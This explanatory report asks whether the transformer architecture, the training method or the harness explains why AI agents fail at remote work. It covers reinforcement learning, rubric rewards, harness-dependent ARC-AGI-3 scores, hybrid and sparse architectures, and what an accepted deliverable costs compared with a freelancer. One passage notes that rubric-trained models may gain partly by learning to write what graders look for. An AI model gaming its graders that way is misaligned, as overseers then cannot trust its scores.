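Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The model tries various approaches, and the ones that work become more common, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

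In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't have caused the failures that disappeared.

It is unclear how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning is new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models from before and after this training hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. The training had mostly made rare successes common. That is useful to an employer, who can't rely on an agent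 that succeeds one time in a hundred. But it suggests that this kind of training may do little for tasks on which the model never succeeds.

### When the answer is slow or hard to judge

If all the attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every *A* in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of 0.5% and 16 attempts, all of them fail 92% of the time. This happens more often on long projects, because more things have to go right.

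Long tasks also take longer to produce each reward. A computer can test a short program in seconds, but an agent that works on a project for 12 hours earns at most two rewards a day. It may take months to learn whether a marketing plan worked. Even then, a single reward for thousands of actions doesn't show which of them mattered.

It is also hard to judge work accurately enough to train on. Suppose an agent produces good work 2% of the time, and an automatic grader approves 90% of good work and 5% of bad work. Almost three quarters of the work it approves is bad, so training would mostly reinforce bad work. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried out on freelance projects also approved mostly bad work, so training with it would have been about as harmful.

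Developers are trying to get better rewards by grading work on separate criteria. An expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "moves the filing fee to the client's account" or "explains the remaining difference". A language model then checks the agent's work against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions this way. It scored up to about 30% higher on a test of medical conversations than a model trained on a grader's overall rating. That test also uses rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to write what such graders look for.

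Agents can also practise in simulated workplaces, with made-up files, software and colleagues. For its model *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI generated thousands of tools, had language models play the users, and trained on the runs that met a rubric. The KLong experiment shows the effect of training on long tasks more clearly, because its reinforcement learning stage raised the agent's score with the same architecture.

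The largest developers now do this for office work too. OpenAI attributes Astra's progress in professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". It published these scores, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the earlier model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on the command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
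| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows across several programs) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers, graded by a model) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |

If training is the main cause of failure, scores should rise fastest where reliable rewards are easy to obtain, and then wherever developers create new ones. Some of the results in the table fit this prediction. Mathematics and command-line scores improved a good deal, design scores hardly did, and business workflow scores more than doubled after targeted training. DeepSWE fits less well, because software is easy to test but the score barely moved. Outsiders also can't tell how much of any gain came from training, because OpenAI may have changed other things. Independent results were also less favorable. Live Science's *OpenAI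 claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol had on one outside firm's version of the GDPval office tasks.

A more basic problem with comparing easily checked work to other work is that mathematics and programming are also self-contained and consist of text. When an agent does worse at designing a bathroom, or at the judgment tasks in METR's tests, any of these differences could be the cause. A fairer comparison would use the same files for two jobs. The agent might calculate what each of the law firm's clients owes, then write to a client who disputes the bill. A program could check the calculations but not the letter. If extra training with good human judges improved the letters as quickly as automatic checks had improved the calculations, that would mean the earlier gap was due to training.

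### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest evidence about tools comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed it to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. The games have no instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

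In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI researchers studied Sol's attempts and found a reason for its low score other than an inability to learn (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

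The researchers changed two settings, keeping the reasoning from turn to turn and replacing deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. The researchers estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model could do much more than its first score suggested.

ARC Prize then tested Astra in both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's results, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also vary with *reasoning effort*, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

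| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra solved nearly everything when it had good memory, even at the lowest reasoning setting. Extra reasoning helped a great deal when memory was poor, but never made up the difference. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't give a reason, but a model that can't reason in private may put more into the notes that the standard harness keeps.

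Astra needed both a better model and a better harness to reach 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing that score with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models ran in different harnesses, but its headline goes too far in dismissing the model's contribution. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's own experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. In the standard harness, Astra's best score was eight times Sol's.

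The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But employers can use the provider's harness, so for them its higher score is the better guide to what an agent can do on tasks like these.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and notes that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI or draw any conclusion about transformers. When it released the test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike office work.

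One of its observations does bear on LeCun's argument. Astra turned each new game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to work out what its actions would do. It made up its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. This is a world model in the ordinary sense, at least for a small world. LeCun could reply that a game on a grid is already made of symbols, unlike the floor of a real building.

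### Ceilings that gave way

The best known early claim of a limit of this kind is *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested whether transformers can combine simple steps into longer procedures. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The researchers also trained the older GPT-3 on large numbers of such problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones, even when it had learned to write out its working. They concluded that transformers match pieces of problems they have seen instead of learning the procedure.

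A year later, *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) described a transformer, about a sixteenth of the size of the one Marcus had criticised, that could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber first trained it with the full working and then removed the steps a few at a time. Ordinary training of the same network had failed beyond four digits, so the limit came from the training method rather than the design. The finding about larger sizes held up better, because Deng and colleagues didn't show that their model could multiply numbers longer than those it had trained on, though an agent at work would use a calculator for this.

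In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar claim about models that reason before answering. They used puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point both failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

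The replies found real faults. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. He also argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors. Length also doesn't explain all the failures, since the ten-disc puzzle takes 1,023 moves, which easily fit in the space available.

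Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When the river crossings were solvable, models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at about eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. So the Apple researchers had found a real weakness in execution, but agents can overcome it. Later that year, a small model using Meyerson and colleagues' harness solved the puzzle with 20 discs without an error.

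ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games, is a set of coloured grids in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and ARC Prize argued that making models bigger would not be enough. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting scores of 95.0% for Astra and 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize may still have been right that size alone was not enough, because the models that did well had also learned to reason at length. It later predicted that AI would keep needing more actions than people in ARC-AGI-3, but within months of the test's release Astra needed about half as many as people did.

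This record is a good reason to distrust the inference from "current models fail at this, however we prompt them" to "transformers can't do it". People have made that inference several times, and better training, longer reasoning or a better harness removed the failure within about three years. Anyone who makes it again should explain why the new failure is different.

The failure of earlier claims about what transformers can't do doesn't show that the next one is wrong. Those claims were about multiplication, the Tower of Hanoi and coloured-grid puzzles, which all have answers that a computer can check at once. Developers can therefore train models on these tasks as soon as a failure becomes well known. Taste in design and the sense that an invoice looks wrong are harder to test this way, so claims about those abilities have had fewer chances to be proved wrong.

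A model can also do well on a test and still have the underlying weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. Poor memory settings explain part of that drop, but Sol still scored below the average person on the public games with better settings. Marcus would expect this of a system that is reliable only near its training examples. Astra did much better on the new games, but a law firm can't wait for a new model every time its work changes.

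## Would a different architecture do better?

If the transformer architecture causes some agent failures, an equally well-trained model with a different architecture should avoid them. This is hard to test because outsiders don't know what architecture the strongest models use.

### What current models are made of

ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that other teams can study an open-weight model's design when its developer publishes a detailed technical report with the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, and they disclose little about the layers inside.

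Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, keeps a public *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted 101 models in it in September 2026. Of these, 21 mix attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text, and one has no attention at all. The other 79 have no such summary layers, though many use modified forms of attention. (The count includes a few older models, such as GPT-2.)

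| Design | Examples from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | Qwen3 235B, GLM-4.5, MiniMax-M2 |
| Attention in every layer, reading only selected tokens | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 |
| Attention mixed with running-summary layers | Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
| Attention, with some layers used more than once | GLM-5.4, Inkling 2 Mini |
| No attention | xLSTM 7B |

The mixed designs, called hybrids, have become more important. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* still described the most capable open models, up to MiniMax-M2, as ordinary transformers. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a hybrid that scored higher on one broad index than any earlier open model.

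The word "transformer" has become less precise as a result. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* calls every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 a transformer, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* calls K3 one too, although only 24 of its 93 layers use standard attention. Raschka argues in *Hybrid Attention* that the ratio of layer types is more informative than the label.

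If GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is an undisclosed hybrid, its successes and failures aren't evidence for or against the pure transformer.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention replaces attention's growing store of keys and values with one matrix *S*. In its simplest form, the layer adds each new token to the matrix and then reads from it with the query:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_tq_t=\sum_{j\le t}v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_t)$$

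The matrix stays the same size, so the millionth token takes no more work to process than the tenth. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, also keep a fixed-size memory but update it differently. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Olmo Hybrid* that one layer of full attention needs 512 MiB of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens. A layer of Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate kind of linear attention, needs 1.05 MiB for a text of any length.

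The sum also makes exact recall less reliable. Suppose each key stands for a supplier and each value for that supplier's account number. If the query matches the third supplier's key, the layer returns the third account number plus some of every other account number whose key overlaps with the third key. The overlaps are zero only if all the keys are at right angles to one another. In Olmo Hybrid, each key has 96 numbers, so at most 96 keys can meet that condition, and some keys in a list of 10,000 suppliers must overlap. Ordinary attention exponentiates the scores, so keys that only partly match the query add very little to the result.

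Gated DeltaNet reduces the interference by fading old content and erasing what it stored under a key before writing something new there. But no update rule lets a fixed-size memory hold an unlimited amount of text. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that pretrained transformers were far better than state-space models at copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book. An agent could search its files instead, but the model would still need to reliably copy details such as an invoice number from one line to the next.

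Hybrids keep some attention layers for this reason. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers help build the query and the attention layers do the lookup.

The memory savings are still large. K3 stores 27 KiB per token, compared with 320 KiB for the older Llama 3.1 70B, so a million tokens take about 28 GB instead of 330. Only part of this saving comes from the linear layers. K3's attention layers also compress their keys and values, and if all 93 layers were attention layers of this kind, the model would need about 105 KiB per token. According to the developer's figures, given in *Foundation Model Engineering*, a smaller model of the same type called Kimi Linear uses up to 75% less cache and writes up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

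Linear layers also make it harder to reuse earlier computation. A provider that has stored the keys and values for a long prompt can reuse those for any opening part of the prompt. A linear layer's running summary can be reused only from a point where the provider saved it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that its linear layers made conventional caching harder, and the company had to write new caching software.

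### Following the cups

Some layers read text in order and keep a running summary. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that common versions, including Mamba, are confined to TC⁰ just as transformers are. Like transformers, they are therefore thought unable to solve the five-cup shell game for every length in a single pass. These layers multiply each entry of their memory separately, so the order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result, whereas the order of the swaps in the shell game does affect where the ball ends up.

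The same paper showed that the limit disappears if the update can mix entries and depends on the input. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) found that a small change to DeltaNet was enough. With that change, the update in Olmo Hybrid is

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-2\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

where α controls fading and β controls erasing, both between 0 and 1. Take a key of (1, −1)/√2 and let β approach 1. The expression in brackets becomes

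$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps two entries of the memory, exactly as one move in the shell game swaps two cups. Without the 2, the same key averages the two entries and loses track of which was which.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models to track variable reassignments in short pieces of code. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the code got longer, while the hybrid's stayed nearly perfect. A hybrid without the factor of 2 was right only 36% of the time after 128 updates.

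They also proved that a hybrid can do a task that neither of its components can do alone, assuming that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. The task is to follow swaps among five pointers and then read the entry in a long list that one of the pointers refers to. The linear layers follow the swaps, and attention reads the list.

A transformer with a chain of thought can do all this by writing out each step, so for an agent the advantage is mostly lower cost. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) supports this by proving that hybrids can solve some problems with a shorter chain of thought than standard transformers need. Its lower bounds don't depend on an unproven conjecture.

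Developers don't seem to have adopted hybrids for this ability. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all leave out the factor of 2. It is an open question whether these models can still follow some sequences that transformers can't.

### Hybrids and transformers with the same training

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia trained several models with 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The model made only of Mamba layers was weaker than the transformer at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid of the two beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

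Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a hybrid in which Gated DeltaNet layers replaced three quarters of the attention layers. The two models were nearly the same size and were trained similarly, though not identically. During pretraining, the hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens and therefore about half the computation.

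| | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU Pro), base model | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| Programming, base model | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Finding information in 64,000 tokens, base model | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU), after fine-tuning | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025), after fine-tuning | 20.4 | 10.2 |

About half of the long-text gain disappears if the hybrid extends its context by the same method as Olmo 3. The drop in mathematics is more worrying for office work, which depends on long chains of reasoning. But the researchers reused most of the fine-tuning they had designed for Olmo 3, and they expect data chosen for the hybrid to help. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply unless they ran it with certain software settings, probably because rounding errors build up as the layer keeps updating its memory.

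They also trained many smaller models and projected the results to larger sizes. A hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The largest model in that experiment had only about 1 billion parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation. The source of the advantage is also unclear. Better tracking of changes may contribute little, because hybrids without the factor of 2 improved with scale almost exactly as well.

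Larger companies have drawn different conclusions. Moonshot's report *Kimi Linear* claims that its hybrid beat full attention in fair comparisons, including after reinforcement learning. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in an earlier model but returned to full attention for M2, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). MiniMax explained that its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard tests but were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

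### Reading only selected tokens

Sparse attention keeps every token's key and value but reads only some of them. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called an indexer, which uses little compute, scores all the earlier tokens. The main attention then reads the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Because the indexer still scores every earlier token, the work per token grows with the length of the text, but much more slowly than with full attention.

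DeepSeek tested this by continuing to train an existing model with sparse attention and matching the rest of the training as closely as it could. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025) includes results on agent tasks:

| Test | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| Work on the command line (Terminal-Bench) | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 38.5% | 40.1% |

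Sparse attention made the model cheaper to run without making it noticeably better or worse. The risk is that the indexer gives a low score to something important, such as the law firm partner's email about travel costs, and the layer then can't use it at all. But full attention might also have given the email almost no weight.

Models from Tencent and Mistral now use versions of DeepSeek's method. Compressed and shared attention can save more memory than linear layers. One model that Raschka lists from September 2026 uses attention in all 40 layers but adds only about 3 KiB per token to its long-range cache, a ninth of K3's figure. High memory use therefore came from earlier attention designs, not attention in general.

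### Using the same layers again

Looped models run some of their layers more than once, so they get more sequential steps from the same weights. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice, for 106 steps per token. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for 48 steps. It uses 3.4 billion different weights per token, but it uses some of them more than once, for a total of 5.4 billion uses, so looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the computation.

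Merrill and Sabharwal's method for tracking cups reuses layers in the same way. Every four layers double the maximum number of swaps it can track, so GLM-5.4's 28 repeated layers would in principle raise that maximum about 128-fold. There is still a maximum as long as the number of loops is fixed.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can loop more times on harder questions. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with the number of loops, up to a point. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) reported that its looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Those larger models came from other developers and were trained differently, so looping may not explain the whole result. The loops serve much the same purpose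 as a chain of thought, but nobody can read the intermediate steps.

### Weights that change during use

The matrix *S* in linear attention already behaves a little like a set of weights that change as the model reads. Some researchers have taken this further by training part of the network during reading. In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google gave a model a small memory network that adjusts its own weights, changing them more for text it predicts badly.

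In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues compared a similar method with other designs, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens. Longer contexts improved the method's predictions as much as they improved a full-attention transformer's, and at 128,000 tokens the method was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But full attention was much better at finding one specific detail in a long text, again because compressing a text into a fixed number of weights loses details.

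These changes normally last for one text. A provider could save the altered weights for each client, which would bring such a model closer to learning a job, but the provider would then have to deal with forgetting and test every altered copy.

### Predicting states instead of text

LeCun's preferred alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second network uses these to predict the numbers for a missing or later part. The model doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree, because the encoder can leave such details out. Training must prevent the encoder from giving the same numbers for everything, which would make every prediction trivially perfect.

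In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot. The model could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. It predicted the result of each possible action and chose the action whose result came closest to the goal. Meta reported that it succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time.

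This is good evidence that the approach works for simple physical tasks, but V-JEPA 2's networks are transformers. LeCun's proposal mainly changes what a model learns to predict. If that change turned out to be necessary for office work, the problem would be training by text prediction, and developers could keep the transformer. There don't seem to be any published scores for a JEPA model on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or METR's tasks.

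### Results on work-like tasks

Kimi K3 provides the best evidence of how a known hybrid does on work-like tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave it these ratings in July on the firm's own version of GDPval's office tasks:

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,668 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,514 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,494 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,190 |

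On the usual scale for such ratings, a 92-point gap means judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on the firm's test of long knowledge-work projects, but it came first, with 53%, on the firm's version of AutomationBench, the test of business workflows.

K3 did much worse on a long simulated cyberattack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times, although the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

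None of this evidence isolates the effect of the architecture. K3 is far ahead of K2.6, which had attention in every layer, but it also has 2.8 times as many parameters and better training data. Moonshot estimates that K3 uses its training computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as the original K2, and attributes this to the design, the data and the training methods together. The Remote Labor Index scores given earlier are all for closed models and commercial agents, so we can't tell from them how well a model known to be a hybrid would do.

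Nobody has yet shown that any alternative does remote work better than a transformer when everything else is equal. This is only weak evidence that the transformer is the best design, because developers have invested far more in it, including years of work on chips, software and training methods to make attention work well. Olmo Hybrid was fine-tuned with methods designed for the transformer it was compared with, and the looped and self-updating models with published comparisons are tiny by current standards. A design that is better for remote work could easily look worse at this stage.

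The results so far count against the idea that one missing component explains agents' failures. Linear layers have made long texts cheaper to process, and K3, a hybrid, has come close to the strongest closed models on office tasks but hasn't surpassed them. The largest advantage in the controlled experiments was a projected 1.9-fold saving in training tokens, and a transformer's developer could make up the difference by training on about twice as much text.

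## What does an accepted piece of work cost, compared with a person's?

An employer has little reason to care which architecture an agent uses if its work is good enough and costs less than a person's. Whether it costs less depends on how often the client accepts the work and on the cost of running the agent and checking the result.

### When is an attempt worth its cost?

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt by the agent, *r* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that the client accepts it, and *H* the price of having a person do the job. Suppose the client keeps trying until an attempt is good enough, and every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The client pays *c* + *r* for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, is back at the start. The expected cost *E* of one accepted result is therefore

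$$E=c+r+(1-p)E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\frac{c+r}{p}.$$

If a run costs $5, checking costs $45 and half of all attempts are acceptable, an accepted result costs $100 on average.

A more cautious client tries the agent once and hires a person if the result is bad. That costs *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average, which is less than *H* only when

$$c+r<pH.$$

If a freelancer charges $200, this client pays $150 on average in the same example.

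Both approaches cost less than hiring a person under the same condition, because (*c* + *r*)/*p* is below *H* whenever *c* + *r* is below *pH*. But the first approach depends on attempts being independent, while the rule for a single attempt doesn't. On METR's tasks, repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail, so a rejected attempt is a sign that the job is beyond the agent, and the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds at some jobs and never at the others, a client who keeps retrying a job of the second kind will keep paying without ever getting acceptable work.

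*H* should include everything the client spends on the human alternative, including the time it takes to find and brief a freelancer, check the work and sometimes ask for changes. Even if checking takes equally long for the agent's work and the person's, it still counts against the agent, because a client who rejects the agent's work and then hires a person has to check twice.

### The Remote Labor Index as a budget

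Projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) have an average price of $632.60, and human evaluators accepted 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's deliverables. Multiplying these figures shows that Fable 5 breaks even if running and checking each attempt costs about $100. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 had an acceptance rate of 8.33%, so its break-even was about $53, and its limit was $50. GPT-5.5 had a break-even of $40 and the same $50 limit. If every run had used its whole budget and checking had been free, only Opus 4.8 would have earned more than it spent, by less than $3 per project.

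Most runs must have cost less than that, since the researchers set the limits so that agents would seldom reach them. Mazeika and colleagues report an average of $2.34 per deliverable in the first round of tests, under a limit of $30. The 2026 runs could be far longer, so they probably cost much more than $2.34. But at any average below $100, Fable 5's work would still be cheaper than a person's, before counting the cost of checking it.

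The average price is also uncertain. Dividing the published total of $143,991 by all 240 projects gives $600, not the published average of $632.60, probably because Mazeika and colleagues have prices for only 95% of the projects. Dividing by that number, about 228, gives almost exactly the published average. The most expensive project cost $22,500, nearly a sixth of the total. Without it, the average would be about $535 and Fable 5's break-even about $85. The prices are what freelancers earned at the time, often several years ago, so the same work would probably cost more today.

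*H* should be the average price of the projects the agent completes, because those are the only fees the client avoids. The six agents in the first round had a total of 25 deliverables accepted, worth $5,768, or about $231 per deliverable. If the projects Fable 5 completed had the same average price, its break-even would be only $37. Their average may be higher, because Fable 5 did about as well on long projects as on short ones, and long projects usually cost more.

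### Better agents and slower checks

The table shows the most a run can cost before hiring a freelancer from the start would be cheaper. An hour of checking costs $50 here, close to the wages in OpenAI's cost estimates for GDPval.

| Chance of acceptance | Average project ($632.60), free checking | Average project, one hour of checking | Median project ($200), free checking | Median project, one hour of checking |
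|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33% (Opus 4.8) | $53 | $3 | $17 | Never pays |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $100 | $50 | $32 | Never pays |
| 50% | $316 | $266 | $100 | $50 |
| 90% | $569 | $519 | $180 | $130 |

If an agent's run on an average project costs $150 and takes an hour to check, trying the agent first costs $733 on average at Fable 5's acceptance rate, $100 more than hiring the freelancer. The average falls to $516 at a 50% acceptance rate and $263 at 90%. On a $200 project, trying the agent first with the same run costs more than hiring the freelancer even at 90%, though a smaller project should also need less computation.

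RLI's evaluators took only about 11 minutes each. But they had the freelancer's work to compare with, which a client wouldn't have, and they were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Much of the first agents' work had such flaws. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer as agents improve, so *r* will probably rise along with *p*.

A few minutes spent checking each attempt could eliminate the first agents' profit. Manus completed $1,720 worth of work in 240 attempts, or $7.17 per attempt. If its runs cost the average of $2.34, that left $4.83 per attempt to pay for checking. This covers about six minutes at $50 an hour, or about 13 minutes at $22 an hour, the average rate RLI's freelancers earned.

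A client can do much better by knowing which jobs to give the agent. Mazeika and colleagues calculate *autoflation*, the percentage by which agents reduce the cost of completing all the projects. For each project, they use the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest successful agent, whichever is lower. They leave out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed, so the result is the saving for a client who knew in advance which attempts would succeed. With Fable 5 at $150 per run and every project at the average price, this client would use the agent on 38 projects and save about $18,300. A client who tried it on all 240 would spend $36,000 to avoid $24,000 in freelancers' fees.

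Real clients are somewhere in between. After a few months, a marketing agency might learn that an agent's logos are usually acceptable but its 3D models never are. It could then use the agent only for logos, where *p* might be 60% rather than the 15.8% average.

### A 474-fold saving that shrinks to 15%

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes the same calculation for office tasks. On the 220 published tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 in wages. Checking a model's work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The paper compares three ways of using a model: accepting its work without checking it, trying it once and having the expert redo bad work, and trying it repeatedly until the work is good. The last three columns show the cost of having the expert do the task divided by the cost of each method, so a number below 1 means that using the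 model raises the cost.

| Model | Win rate against experts | No checking | One attempt, then the expert | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task. After one attempt, checking and any rework, the average task cost $307, 15% less than the $361 for an expert working alone. Checking and rework also reduced the gain in speed, from 90 times as fast to 1.12 times with one attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts. GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per task, but using it lost money because its work was too rarely good enough to justify the expert's time spent checking it.

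The price of running the model hardly affects these results. If GPT-5 had been free, the saving from one attempt would still have been 15%. A model has to succeed at about 24% of tasks before the savings cover the $86 cost of checking. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about four times cheaper if an expert still checked everything.

Patwardhan and colleagues think the last column understates how well the model does, because an expert can improve the instructions after a failure and gets faster at reviewing. They also left out the time spent checking a human expert's work. But the calculation treats attempts at the same task as independent, which makes the model look better than it is if it keeps making the same mistake. The checking time comes from graders who were comparing deliverables, so a manager reading a single report might need more or less time.

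The result also depends on what counts as failure. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated only about 29% of its work bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest usable but weaker than the human version, and sometimes preferred GPT-5's. An employer who accepted all the usable work would accept about 82% of GPT-5's work and pay about $151 per task instead of $307. Some of that saving comes from accepting lower quality. A company might accept a plainer slide deck for an internal meeting, but not for a sales pitch.

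These figures are for models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 74% on GDPval, counting ties, which would halve the cost of a task if running the model still cost under a dollar. Longer runs by newer agents can cost so much more that the model's price matters again. Fable 5, for example, cost $32 per run on Mercor's accounting tasks.

### When reviewers can't keep up

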